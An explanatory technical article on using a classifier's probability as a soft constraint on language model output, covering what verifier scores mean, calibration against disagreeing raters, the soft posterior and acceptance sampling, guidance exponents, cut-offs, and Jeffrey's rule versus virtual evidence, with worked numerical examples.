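# Probabilistic verifiers: using a classifier's probability as a soft constraint on generated text

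## Language models, verifiers and what a verifier's probability means

A probabilistic verifier is a trained model that takes in a finished text and returns a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text has some property, such as being polite, free of toxic language, or a correct answer. Developers use these numbers to steer language models. A soft constraint raises the probability of a text that scores 0.9 relative to one that scores 0.2 without ruling out either, whereas a filter accepts or rejects each text outright. How far to trust the result depends on what the number means, and the people who build and use verifiers mean several different things by it.

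### From tokens to whole texts

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. If "Thanks" has probability 0.5 as the first token, "again" then has 0.4, and the marker that ends the text then has 0.9, the reply "Thanks again" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. So for any given prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over complete texts. This is the base distribution, p(x), where x is a complete text and "base" means before any constraint is imposed.

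An attribute, A, is a property someone wants the text to have, with A = 1 if the text has it and A = 0 if not. A verifier is a model that evaluates whether a complete text has the attribute. When the verifier outputs only yes or no, the natural way to use it is hard conditioning, which removes the texts that fail and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1.

Suppose a model has only four possible replies to a complaint, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the verifier accepts only the 0.4 and 0.2 replies. Hard conditioning removes the other two and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.6, which gives about 0.67 and 0.33. The first reply is still twice as likely as the second, because dividing by the same number doesn't change the relative probabilities of the remaining texts.

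This is easy to calculate with four replies, but with a real model the number of complete responses grows exponentially with their length. *BEAVER* (2025) describes this obstacle to computing the total probability of the responses that pass (0.6 in the example). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different texts of twenty tokens. Most of them have almost no probability, but the rare failures are among them, and sampling seldom produces them.

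### Why politeness needs a verifier

Some constraints are rules about tokens, which a program can enforce without a trained classifier. Examples are "never print these three words in a row" and "the output must be valid JSON" (a common data format). At each step, the program blocks any token that would leave no valid way to complete the text. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, call these constraints syntactic and distinguish them from semantic ones, such as toxicity, sentiment and politeness. Their example is the remark "he's got some attitude!", which is snarky, though the snark is hard to attribute to any one token.

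Swearing can also distort a verifier's scores. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compares human ratings with scores from the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The comment "holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83 for toxicity, though every rater found it not toxic at all. "Nofuckingbody" scored 0.21, but the same letters with spaces between the words scored 0.93. Perspective is a trained classifier, not a list of bad words, so training alone doesn't stop a verifier from judging text by its vocabulary.

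An intermediate option is to give every token a weight and multiply the weights together. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, fit a classifier of this form because it makes some later computations easy. They also show that attributes depart from this form to varying extents. A token's weight doesn't depend on its context, so "perfect" counts the same in "perfect, thank you" as in "perfect, you broke it again".

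The remaining option is a verifier that works on the text as a whole, usually a neural network. Ahmed and colleagues first define a verifier as a function that returns 1 for texts with the attribute and 0 for the rest. Their target is the language model's distribution conditioned on the texts that get a 1. They then note that in practice there is some uncertainty about whether a given text has the attribute, so, in "a slight abuse of notation", they use the same symbol for a model's estimate of the probability that the answer is 1. They call this a probabilistic verifier. The formula keeps the same form, but it now multiplies each text's base probability by a fraction, f(x), instead of by 0 or 1.

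"Probabilistic verifier" has an older, unrelated meaning in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. There it means a procedure that checks a written proof by testing randomly chosen parts of it. In the standard definition, every true statement has a proof that the verifier always accepts, and the verifier accepts any purported proof of a false statement at most half the time. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses this definition in one of its proofs. The probability in this definition comes from the verifier's random choices, whereas a verifier that steers a language model doesn't need randomness and can give the same text a probability of 0.7 on every run.

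### Where the number comes from

Most probabilistic verifiers are classifiers that end in a sigmoid. The network computes a number z, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps it to a score between 0 and 1. For example, a z of 0.85 gives a score of about 0.70. The toxicity verifier of Ahmed and colleagues is a classifier built on RoBERTa, a pre-trained language network, and they use 1 minus its score to steer away from toxic text.

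The other common source is a large language model used as a judge. The developer shows it the text, asks whether the text is polite, and reads the probability of "yes" as the next token. If "yes" has probability 0.63 and "no" has 0.27, with the rest spread over other words, dividing 0.63 by the sum of the two gives a verifier probability of 0.7.

Neither recipe is enough to make 0.7 a trustworthy probability. A sigmoid returns a number between 0 and 1 whatever the network has learned, and the judge's number is primarily a prediction about a word. To be trustworthy, the scores must also be calibrated, meaning that a fraction v of the texts given score v have the attribute. For example, if a politeness verifier is calibrated, about 700 of every 1,000 replies it scores 0.7 are polite.

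"In fact polite" is where the trouble starts.

### Four meanings of 0.7

A score of 0.7 can stand for any of these:

- Rater share: 70% of the people who might judge the text would say yes.
- Confidence: the text either has the attribute or lacks it, and the verifier puts a 70% chance on its having it.
- Degree: the attribute is present to the extent of 0.7, as a glass can be 70% full.
- Rank: the text belongs above those that score 0.6 and below those that score 0.8, and the number carries no other information.

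Authors often don't distinguish the probability that a text has an attribute from the degree to which it has it. Weng and colleagues introduce their classifier's output as "the probability (or degree)" to which a text satisfies the attribute. The algebra is the same either way, which is probably why authors don't choose. Two examples show that the choice matters. One is a message to a colleague, "Great job on the slides, I almost stayed awake", where the attribute is politeness. The other is a ten-step proof in which step six swaps a limit and an integral without justifying the swap, where the attribute is correctness.

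Treating the probability as the share of raters who agree works very well for the message, which some readers will take as friendly teasing and others as a dig. If seven in ten find it polite, 0.7 describes the situation fully, because no further fact could show either group to be wrong. Seven in ten mathematicians might also accept step six of the proof, but their votes are only evidence about whether the step is valid, and a single counterexample would show that all seven were wrong.

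For the proof, confidence is the right reading. The swap is either legitimate or not, and 0.7 reflects the verifier's incomplete checking. An hour of careful checking would move the number to 0 or 1. For the message, the confidence has to be about some fact, such as whether the sender meant it kindly or whether most readers would find it polite. Each of these replaces the original attribute with a new one, and the answer can be far from the share of raters who call the message polite. If 55% of readers find the message polite, a perfectly informed verifier of majority opinion returns 1.

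Politeness also comes in degrees. Every reader might be certain that the message is fairly polite with a sting in it. Graded labels record these degrees. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, participants labelled 39% of the comments "slightly" or "moderately" toxic and only 8% "very" or "extremely" toxic. Degrees are less suited to correctness. An examiner may give a flawed proof nine marks out of ten for the work in it, but it still fails as a proof. If everyone can see the flaw, the proof has a degree of correctness of 0.9, but the confidence that it is correct is 0.

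Both examples allow the score to be read as a rank, because a rank only requires an order. The message ranks above an open insult and below a plain thank-you, and the proof ranks above one that divides by zero. Any rescaling that keeps the order works equally well. For example, squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.4 gives 0.64 and 0.16, so the order stays the same, but the first score is now four times the second instead of twice. This doesn't matter when picking the best of several drafts, but it changes the distribution of texts under a soft constraint, which multiplies probabilities by the scores.

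A score that only ranks responses can be converted into a probability by counting how often responses with similar scores are correct. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses two evaluators, a reward model that returns a real-valued score, which may be miscalibrated, and a yes-or-no verifier whose verdict defines correctness. It links them through the probability that a response passes the verifier given its reward score. To estimate that probability for a score of 0.7, one can collect 100 responses with scores near 0.7 and run the verifier on each. If 30 pass, the estimated probability is 0.3, not 0.7.

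### The Perspective API's definition of its score

Perspective is a good test of these distinctions because Jigsaw published a definition of the score and many people relied on it. The free service opened in 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity and report finding 241 papers that use or study it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to an alternative.

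Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. The meaning of the score is less settled. Nieman Lab reported that, at the launch, Jigsaw's president Jared Cohen explained that the scores reflected how similar a comment was to comments people had called toxic. A score of that kind is closest to a degree or a rank. In Jigsaw's later documentation, the score indicates "how likely it is that a reader would perceive the comment" as having the attribute. For example, "You are an idiot" might get 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. This makes the score a rater share. Google's technical specification for the same service, however, describes probability scores as a "level of confidence in the attribute label".

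Both readings appear in one paragraph of advice to moderators, in a copy of the documentation kept by ModsysML, a maker of moderation software. There, a score of 0.9 means that 9 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic, while scores between 0.3 and 0.7 mark comments "about which the model is uncertain". But if the score is the share of people who would consider a comment toxic, a score near 0.5 doesn't imply uncertainty, because the model can predict with high confidence that about half of readers would consider the comment toxic.

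A user who had read the documentation asked Unitary, which also offers toxicity classifiers, whether its scores were probabilities in Perspective's sense or measured the extent of the toxicity. Unitary replied that they were probabilities, similar to Perspective's, and that 0.7 sounded like a good starting threshold. Researchers have mostly repeated the definition of a score as the share of people who would find a text toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), for instance, explains a score of 0.7 as 7 out of 10 people.

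The training data support interpreting the verifier's probability as the share of people who would call a comment toxic. Between three and ten crowdworkers marked each comment as toxic or not, and the label was the fraction who marked it toxic, so six out of ten gave 0.6. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) also describes this procedure. The labels are rough, since three raters can produce only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and even seven yeses out of ten are compatible with a share in the wider population of anywhere from about 40% to 90%. But a network trained on millions of such labels can average away much of that noise, so roughness alone would not rule out this interpretation.

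The normalisation after training is more damaging. According to Jigsaw's technical documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues cite, the scores are normalised to a dataset that is half toxic and half not. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the score doesn't match the prevalence of toxic comments, their severity or agreement among annotators. Suppose that 70% of the comments scored 0.7 on the balanced set are toxic. A toxic comment is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely to get that score as a harmless one. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds that a comment with that score is toxic are 2.3 × 5/95, or about 0.12, which is a probability of 11% rather than 70%.

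Field data support the same conclusion. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) found that, for tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British election, a Perspective score of about 0.7 corresponded to a 0.2 probability of toxicity. That probability is the chance that a majority of five annotators would call the tweet toxic, which isn't the quantity Jigsaw defined, but the curves fitted to each annotator separately also ran well below Perspective's scores. Scores also vary with language. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that a moderator would remove, on average, four times as many tweets when scoring them in German as when scoring their English translations. If the score were the share of raters who find a tweet toxic, this gap would mean that German readers are much more easily offended than English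 readers, but Nogara and colleagues attribute it to the model.

Jigsaw defined its score as a share of raters, but on a new body of text it is safest to treat the score as a rank. Vidgen and colleagues similarly conclude that a higher score from an abuse classifier usually means a higher chance of abuse, but that a score twice as high doesn't necessarily mean twice the chance.

### Disagreement among raters and ignorance of a fact

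Perspective's problems might be specific to Perspective, but the gap between rater share and confidence is more general, because it affects what calibration means. Testing a verifier requires knowing which texts have the attribute, and for politeness or toxicity the only source is people, who disagree. The five annotators of the British tweets had weeks of training and used the same definition of toxicity, yet out of the same 1,000 tweets, one marked 12 as toxic and another marked 103.

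Majority voting is the usual way to settle disagreement between raters, but it makes a verifier whose probabilities reflect that disagreement look badly calibrated. Suppose seven out of ten raters find each of ten messages polite, and a verifier returns 0.7 for all ten. The majority label is "polite" every time, so 100% of the messages scored 0.7 count as polite. To be well calibrated against these labels, the verifier would have to return 1.0, even though three out of ten raters disagreed.

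Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed the effect on real data in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They compared a RoBERTa classifier with an oracle that returned the observed shares of the 100 votes. They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy. The oracle had an error of 0.25 and RoBERTa 0.14, so the oracle scored worse even though its probabilities matched the vote shares for every pair.

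Temperature scaling, a standard fix for miscalibration, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant chosen to make the scores fit held-out labels. It cut RoBERTa's calibration error against the majority label from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between RoBERTa's predictions and the actual vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Baan and colleagues propose comparing the predicted probabilities with the vote shares for each text, instead of using the majority as the standard.

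Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, agree about the majority vote but keep the pooled error measure, computing it against the label of a randomly drawn annotator. Their synthetic example has three clusters of points, two clear-cut and a middle one on which annotators split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling on majority labels lowered the error against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error against a random annotator from 6.26% to 9.64%. It made the scores more extreme because the majority label in the middle cluster is always the same. They propose fitting the correction to the annotators' actual answers instead. One answer per text was enough, because the disagreement shows up across texts even when each text has only one answer.

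A verifier can still meet one group's standard and fail the other's. If half of readers find one message polite and 90% find another polite, a verifier that returns 0.7 for both is calibrated in the pooled sense but wrong about each message. Baan and colleagues' test detects this error, but it needs many raters per text, which few datasets have.

Calibration against a random rater lets us define A, in both of the earlier examples, as the answer of one suitable judge drawn at random. For the message about the slides, f(x) is then the rater share, provided the verifier knows it. For the proof, if the judges are competent and take their time, they all give the same answer, and f(x) is the verifier's confidence about what that answer is. Who counts as a suitable judge matters, as the spread between 12 and 103 toxic tweets suggests.

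The definition doesn't separate disagreement among people from the model's own ignorance, because both can affect the same probability. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual explanation of calibration is ambiguous. It says an event with 70% probability should happen 70% of the time, but doesn't specify whether the event is a person choosing a label or the model being right. The paper proposes using the probability to represent variation among people and a separate tool to predict the model's errors. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) takes a similar approach, training on the spread of annotators' labels and estimating the model's own uncertainty separately.

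A verifier can give two messages the same probability of being polite for different reasons. One message might get 0.7 because the verifier correctly predicts that 70% of readers find it polite. For another, the verifier might be unable to distinguish between two equally likely cases, one where 90% of readers find the message polite and one where 50% do. The chance that a random reader finds it polite is then the average, which is also 0.7. A soft constraint gives both messages the same weight. A better verifier would move the second message to 0.9 or 0.5 and leave the first at 0.7.

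## Conditioning on a probability instead of a verdict

Hard conditioning deletes a set of texts. A probabilistic verifier gives most texts a score strictly between 0 and 1, so it is not obvious which texts to delete. The developer has to decide how much each text should count, and can use Bayes' rule to do so.

### The soft posterior

Suppose a language model produces text x with probability p(x), and the text then has the attribute with probability f(x). The probability of getting both text x and A = 1 is p(x)f(x). Adding this product up over all possible texts gives the overall probability that A = 1. This is the base rate, μ, and it equals the average score over the base distribution. Bayes' rule divides the joint probability by the base rate to get the probability of x given that A = 1:

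q(x) = p(x)f(x) / μ

This distribution is the soft posterior. In Bayesian terms, a posterior is a distribution that takes some evidence into account. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) is an early use of the idea for text generation. Citing Bayes' rule, Yang and Klein multiply a language model's probabilities by a classifier's and rescale the result. Their classifier works on unfinished text, which creates additional difficulties, but they aim for the same distribution.

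If every score is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to hard conditioning, and μ is the share of texts that pass. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses this version as the target for training models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Suppose a model's replies to a complaint fall into three groups, and every reply in a group gets the same politeness score. Curt replies have a total base probability of 0.5 and a score of 0.1, neutral replies have 0.3 and 0.5, and warm replies have 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying each group's base probability by its score gives 0.05, 0.15 and 0.18, which add up to μ = 0.38. Dividing each product by 0.38 gives new probabilities of 0.13 for curt, 0.39 for neutral and 0.47 for warm (they add up to 0.99 because of rounding).

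Warm replies start out 0.4 times as likely as curt ones and end up 3.6 times as likely. The ratio grows by a factor of nine because warm replies score 0.9 and curt ones score 0.1. The relative probabilities of replies within each group don't change, because those replies all have the same score.

### Sampling by acceptance

The developer can draw from q without listing every text the model might write, which would be impossible for a real model. The developer generates a complete text, computes its score f(x), and accepts the text with that probability, repeating these steps after each rejection.

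This works because accepted texts follow the distribution q. For x to be the first accepted text, on attempt j, the first j − 1 attempts must end in rejection, which has probability (1 − μ)^(j−1), and x must be generated and accepted on attempt j, which has probability p(x)f(x). Multiplying these probabilities and summing over all j gives p(x)f(x)/μ, which is q(x). Each attempt succeeds with probability μ, so the average number of attempts is 1/μ, or about 2.6 in the example.

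*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) applies this method to language model outputs and credits it to John von Neumann's work of 1951. The general rule includes a scaling factor, which can reduce the number of attempts here. If no text scores above 0.9, the developer can divide every score by 0.9 before deciding whether to keep the text. Warm replies then always pass, the relative chances of the three groups stay the same, and the average falls to about 2.4 attempts. This agrees with the analysis in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), where the computation needed grows with the largest ratio of q(x) to p(x). For a warm reply that ratio is 0.9/0.38, also about 2.4.

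Acceptance sampling needs many attempts when the attribute is rare. Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, the first lines of 154 Shakespearean couplets to complete. A completion counted as a success if it had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. The unsteered model failed all 154 times, which suggests a base rate below about 2%. At that rate, acceptance sampling would need at least 50 attempts per couplet, and possibly thousands.

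A developer can also cap the number of attempts. In the example, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.62^5, or about 9%. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap of five when generating the steps of a solution to a reasoning problem, and proves that anything accepted within the cap still follows the target distribution exactly. If all five candidates fail, the method samples one of them with weight f/(1 − f). Each candidate had probability 1 − f of being rejected, so dividing by 1 − f corrects for the rejection step, and multiplying by f applies the intended weight. The result is approximate because there are only five rejects to choose from.

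### How much the average score rises

Under the soft posterior, the average score is the sum of q(x)f(x) over all texts. Substituting the formula for q turns this into the base distribution's average of f², divided by μ. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so:

average score under q = μ + Var(f)/μ

Here Var(f) is the variance of the scores over the base distribution. In the example, the average of f² is 0.242 and μ² is 0.144, so the variance is 0.098. The average score therefore rises from 0.38 to 0.38 + 0.098/0.38, or 0.637.

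So the rise depends on how widely the scores spread. If half of a model's texts score 0.6 and the other half 0.8, the average rises only from 0.7 to 0.714. If every text gets the same score, q is the base distribution. At the other extreme, a verifier that returns only 0 and 1 has variance μ(1 − μ), the largest possible for a given mean, and the formula gives μ + (1 − μ) = 1, the same as hard conditioning. The politeness verifier's variance is 41% of that maximum, so the average score rises 41% of the way from 0.38 to 1.

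### Why a third of the replies may still lack the attribute

If the verifier's scores are calibrated, an average score of 0.637 means that about 36% of replies drawn from q are not polite. This is puzzling, because the derivation conditioned on A = 1, and a distribution conditioned on politeness should contain only polite replies.

The derivation conditioned on pairs of a text and a value of A, and kept only the pairs with A = 1. The soft posterior keeps the texts from those pairs but drops the values, so the texts have to be judged again, and the new judgement can differ from the old one. Whether this is a defect depends on what the score means.

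Suppose the constraint is politeness and A is the answer of one rater drawn at random. A developer could then replace the verifier with people by generating a reply, showing it to a random rater, and keeping it if the rater says it is polite. This accepts reply x with probability f(x), so q is exactly the distribution of replies that one random rater approved. A second random rater approves of these replies 63.7% of the time, and the other 36% is ordinary disagreement between people.

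Mathematical proofs are different, since a proof is valid or invalid whoever reads it. Suppose the three groups are proofs that a verifier scores at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and that the verifier is calibrated, so half of the proofs it scores at 0.5 are valid. Conditioning on validity gives the groups shares of 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47, the same as under q, but keeps only the valid proofs in each group. Within a group, the verifier can't distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones, so q keeps both. In total, q gives 36% of its probability to invalid proofs.

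Fadeeva and colleagues describe their target, when the verifier is calibrated, as the posterior over solutions conditioned on correctness. That is right for someone with only the information available to the verifier, but anyone who could check the solutions would arrive at a different distribution. The notation that Ahmed and colleagues carry over from yes-or-no verifiers has a similar problem, because many of the outputs can lack the attribute when scores are fractional.

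It also means that better sampling can't always eliminate outputs that lack the attribute. Yang and Klein warn that FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute in every output. They blame errors in judging unfinished text and a shortcut that considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. Their couplets can fail only for those reasons, because every finished line clearly passes or fails a set of rules. In the example, a perfect sampler with a fractional verifier would still miss the attribute 36% of the time.

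### Raising the score to a power

A developer who wants more than 64% polite replies can multiply the base probabilities by f(x)^γ instead of f(x). The guidance exponent γ sets how strongly the verifier affects the output. At γ = 0 the verifier has no effect, at γ = 1 the result is the soft posterior, and as γ grows, the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring texts. With γ = 2, the curt, neutral and warm replies have shares of 0.02, 0.31 and 0.67, and the average score is 0.76.

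If the score f(x) is the fraction of people who approve of a reply, two raters drawn independently both approve with probability f(x)². So γ = 2 gives the distribution of replies that two random raters approved, and the average score of 0.76 is the chance that a third would also approve. With γ = 10, ten raters must all approve. The average score is then about 0.90, but acceptance sampling takes around 14 attempts per reply unless the developer rescales the scores.

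This interpretation fails for proofs. Careful examiners agree about a proof, so for proofs scored 0.5, the chance that two of them both approve is 0.5, not 0.25. Running the verifier again gives the same score, so squaring the score counts the same evidence twice.

The average still rises to 0.76, so more of the output is valid, but the mix of valid proofs is badly distorted. Proofs that the verifier scores at 0.1 make up 13% of the valid proofs the model would write. At γ = 2, valid proofs from that group make up 0.2% of the output. If the verifier gives low scores to unfamiliar methods, these may well be the proofs a mathematician most wants to see.

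Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a high reward, offers a different justification for the exponent. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model's distribution, p. The penalty is usually a constant β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(x)/p(x)) over texts drawn from the new distribution, π. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best possible distribution for a reward r(x) as p(x) multiplied by exp(r(x)/β), then rescaled to sum to 1.

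If the reward is log f(x), the multiplier becomes f(x)^(1/β), so γ = 1/β. This is because the objective, the average of log f minus β times the KL divergence from p, equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from the distribution proportional to p(x)f(x)^(1/β). The objective is therefore highest when that second divergence is zero. Here γ reflects how far the developer is willing to move from the base model for a higher score, so it doesn't have to be a count of approvals or a whole number. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and the result a generalised Bayes update. Yang and Klein note that the strength would be trivial to adjust, but they don't adjust it because doing so departs from their Bayesian derivation.

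Most practitioners have been less strict, and the habit of using large exponents comes partly from image generation. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier's probability to steer an image model towards a chosen class, such as corgis. With an exponent of 1, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but people could see that they didn't match it. Larger exponents brought the probability close to 100% and made the images match the class, but also made them less varied. Raising the exponent from 1 to 10 increased precision, which measures how realistic the images are, from 0.56 to 0.76, but reduced recall, which measures how much of the real images' variety the model covers, from 0.65 to 0.44. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, still describes exponents above 1 as typical and reports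 the same loss of diversity.

A large exponent may be needed partly because the classifier is weak. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) tried exponents from 0.25 to 2 with a more robust classifier and found that 1 worked better. But the image model in that experiment already took the class as an input. When Dhariwal and Nichol used such a model with an ordinary classifier, 1 also beat 10 on their overall measure of image quality, so the improvement can't be credited to the more robust classifier alone.

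Fadeeva and colleagues compared four exponents on five reasoning benchmarks. Their method generates five solutions step by step, weighting each candidate step by a verifier's score and by a prediction of eventual success, both raised to the exponent. It then takes the most common answer. Average accuracy was 59.5% with an exponent of 1, 61.9% with 5, 63.1% with 10 and 62.5% with 20. All five candidates were rejected at 46% of steps with an exponent of 1 and at 71% with 20.

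Fadeeva and colleagues suggest a default exponent of 10 to 20, but in their separate test on subsets of three benchmarks, accuracy usually peaked between 3 and 5. They also prove a limit on how much verifier errors can change the output distribution. If every score is within about 10% of the ideal verifier's, the probability of any set of texts changes by at most 5 percentage points with an exponent of 1 and at most 46 with an exponent of 10.

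### Soft weights or a threshold

A simpler method is to discard every text that scores below a cut-off and treat the rest alike. The table compares two cut-offs with soft weights for the complaint replies. The last column gives the KL divergence from the base distribution. The figures for how much sampling is needed assume that the scores are not rescaled.

| Rule | Curt | Neutral | Warm | Average score | Attempts per accepted reply | KL divergence |
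|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft posterior (γ = 1) | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 0.34 |
| Keep scores of at least 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 2 | 0.69 |
| γ = 2 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 0.75 |
| Keep scores of at least 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 5 | 1.61 |

The cut-off at 0.5 takes the least compute of the four rules that use the verifier, and its average score is slightly higher than the soft posterior's. But it produces fewer warm replies, 40% against 47%, because it treats a score of 0.5 as being just as good as 0.9. It also moves twice as far from the base distribution as the soft posterior does, and nearly as far as γ = 2, which achieves a much higher average score. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 stops weaker replies from counting as much as warm ones, because only warm replies are left.

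On the other hand, the soft posterior includes some texts that the verifier scores very low. Curt replies are only 13% of its output but about a third of its impolite replies. This might be tolerable in customer service, but a cut-off is more sensible when the score is the probability that a medical instruction is safe. A cut-off also works with less accurate probabilities, since the verifier only has to put each text on the correct side of the threshold.

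Most direct comparisons of the two approaches come from choosing training material. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (2024) describes asking a language model to judge training examples and keeping those with the highest probability of "yes", which the researchers expected to be a reliable measure of quality. In *ScalingFilter* (2024), this kind of strict selection produced a better language model than random sampling that favoured higher scores. The consequences may differ for generated text, because the top-scoring part of a large training corpus can still be varied, which isn't true of a handful of replies to one prompt.

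*NoiseRater* (2026) found the opposite in image generation. A trained rater scored four samples of random noise for each training step. Using only the top-scored sample lowered recall from 0.232 to 0.207, while weighting all four by their scores lowered it only to 0.221 and gave slightly better images overall. These differences are small, but they are in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

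The closest evidence for text comes from Fadeeva and colleagues, who compared their steering method with beam search. Beam search always continues the highest-scoring partial solutions, so it is harsher than a fixed cut-off. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average overlap between solutions to the same problem. On 100 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, diversity was 0.49 without steering, 0.28 with their method at an exponent of 5, and about 0.14 with beam search. Their method found at least one correct solution for 85 of the problems, while beam search did so for 78 or 82, depending on which score guided it. Rohatgi and colleagues also treat steering as sampling instead of a search for the highest score, partly because of evidence that sampling works better with imperfect verifiers.

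Diversity is a weaker argument against cut-offs when the verdict is certain. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, and hard conditioning keeps every valid proof at its original relative probability. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that this distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any that contains only correct answers. They do worry about lost diversity, but attribute it to how reinforcement learning fits the target, by concentrating on some correct answers and neglecting others. Discarding incorrect proofs does no harm, but a cut-off on an uncertain score also discards good texts, such as the one in ten curt replies that a rater would have found polite.

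A developer can also combine the two approaches by dropping every reply that scores below 0.5 and weighting the rest by their scores. This gives 45% neutral and 55% warm replies, with an average score of 0.72, and takes three attempts per reply. It removes the most doubtful texts and still favours warm replies over neutral ones, but the developer has to choose a cut-off, preferably by a method that guarantees a maximum error rate.

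## Other meanings of a soft constraint

Researchers also use "soft constraint", and related terms such as "soft evidence" and "soft reward", for calculations that turn the same scores into different distributions. Jeffrey's rule sets the probability of the attribute to a chosen value, a quota sets the average score, and a reward with a penalty balances the score against distance from the base model. The choice of calculation changes the shares of the complaint replies. Curt, neutral and warm replies have base shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and politeness scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the soft posterior gives them shares of 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47.

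### Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence

Suppose one random rater judges each reply, and the developer sorts the replies into an approved pile and a rejected pile. The approved pile follows the soft posterior. In the rejected pile, each reply has weight p(x)(1 − f(x)), which gives shares of 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03. Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965, draws from the approved pile with probability r and from the rejected pile the rest of the time:

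probability of x = r × p(x)f(x)/μ + (1 − r) × p(x)(1 − f(x))/(1 − μ)

With r = 0.9, the shares are 0.19, 0.38 and 0.43. Setting r to 1 gives the soft posterior, and setting it to the base rate, 0.38, gives the base distribution. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (Yu, 2021) describes the updated distribution as the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original that gives the attribute its required probability.

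The 0.9 refers only to the first rater's verdicts. A second rater would approve of 60% of these replies, compared with 64% under the soft posterior.

Virtual evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988, specifies how strong the evidence is instead of the probability that results from it. Suppose a clerk records the raters' verdicts and gets one in ten wrong, and the developer keeps every reply that the clerk records as approved. A reply then survives with probability 0.9f(x) + 0.1(1 − f(x)), which is 0.18 for curt, 0.5 for neutral and 0.82 for warm replies. Multiplying these by the base shares and rescaling gives the shares among surviving replies, which are 0.22, 0.37 and 0.41. The raters actually approved of 85% of the surviving replies, not 90%, because they approved of only 38% of replies before filtering.

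A more careful clerk, whose "approved" is about 15 times as likely after a real approval as after a rejection, would bring the figure to 90%, and the shares would then match those from Jeffrey's rule. *Evidence or Marginal?* (2026) credits Chan and Darwiche with showing that each method translates into the other in this way. With Jeffrey's rule, the developer starts by knowing the make-up of the final pile, while with Pearl's method, the developer starts by knowing the reliability of the clerk. *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (2025) points out that Jeffrey's rule also rescales the two branches separately, while Pearl's method uses a single constant for both, so a rare verdict stays relatively rare.

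The gap widens when the event is rare. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) gives the example of a disease that affects 1% of people. The test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it, and someone who reads the result in the dark is 80% sure that it was positive. Jeffrey's rule takes 80% as the new probability of a positive result, which makes the chance of disease 12%. Pearl's method takes the reading as evidence that favours a positive result by four to one. Only about 6% of tests are positive, so this evidence raises the probability of a positive result to 20%, which makes the chance of disease 3%.

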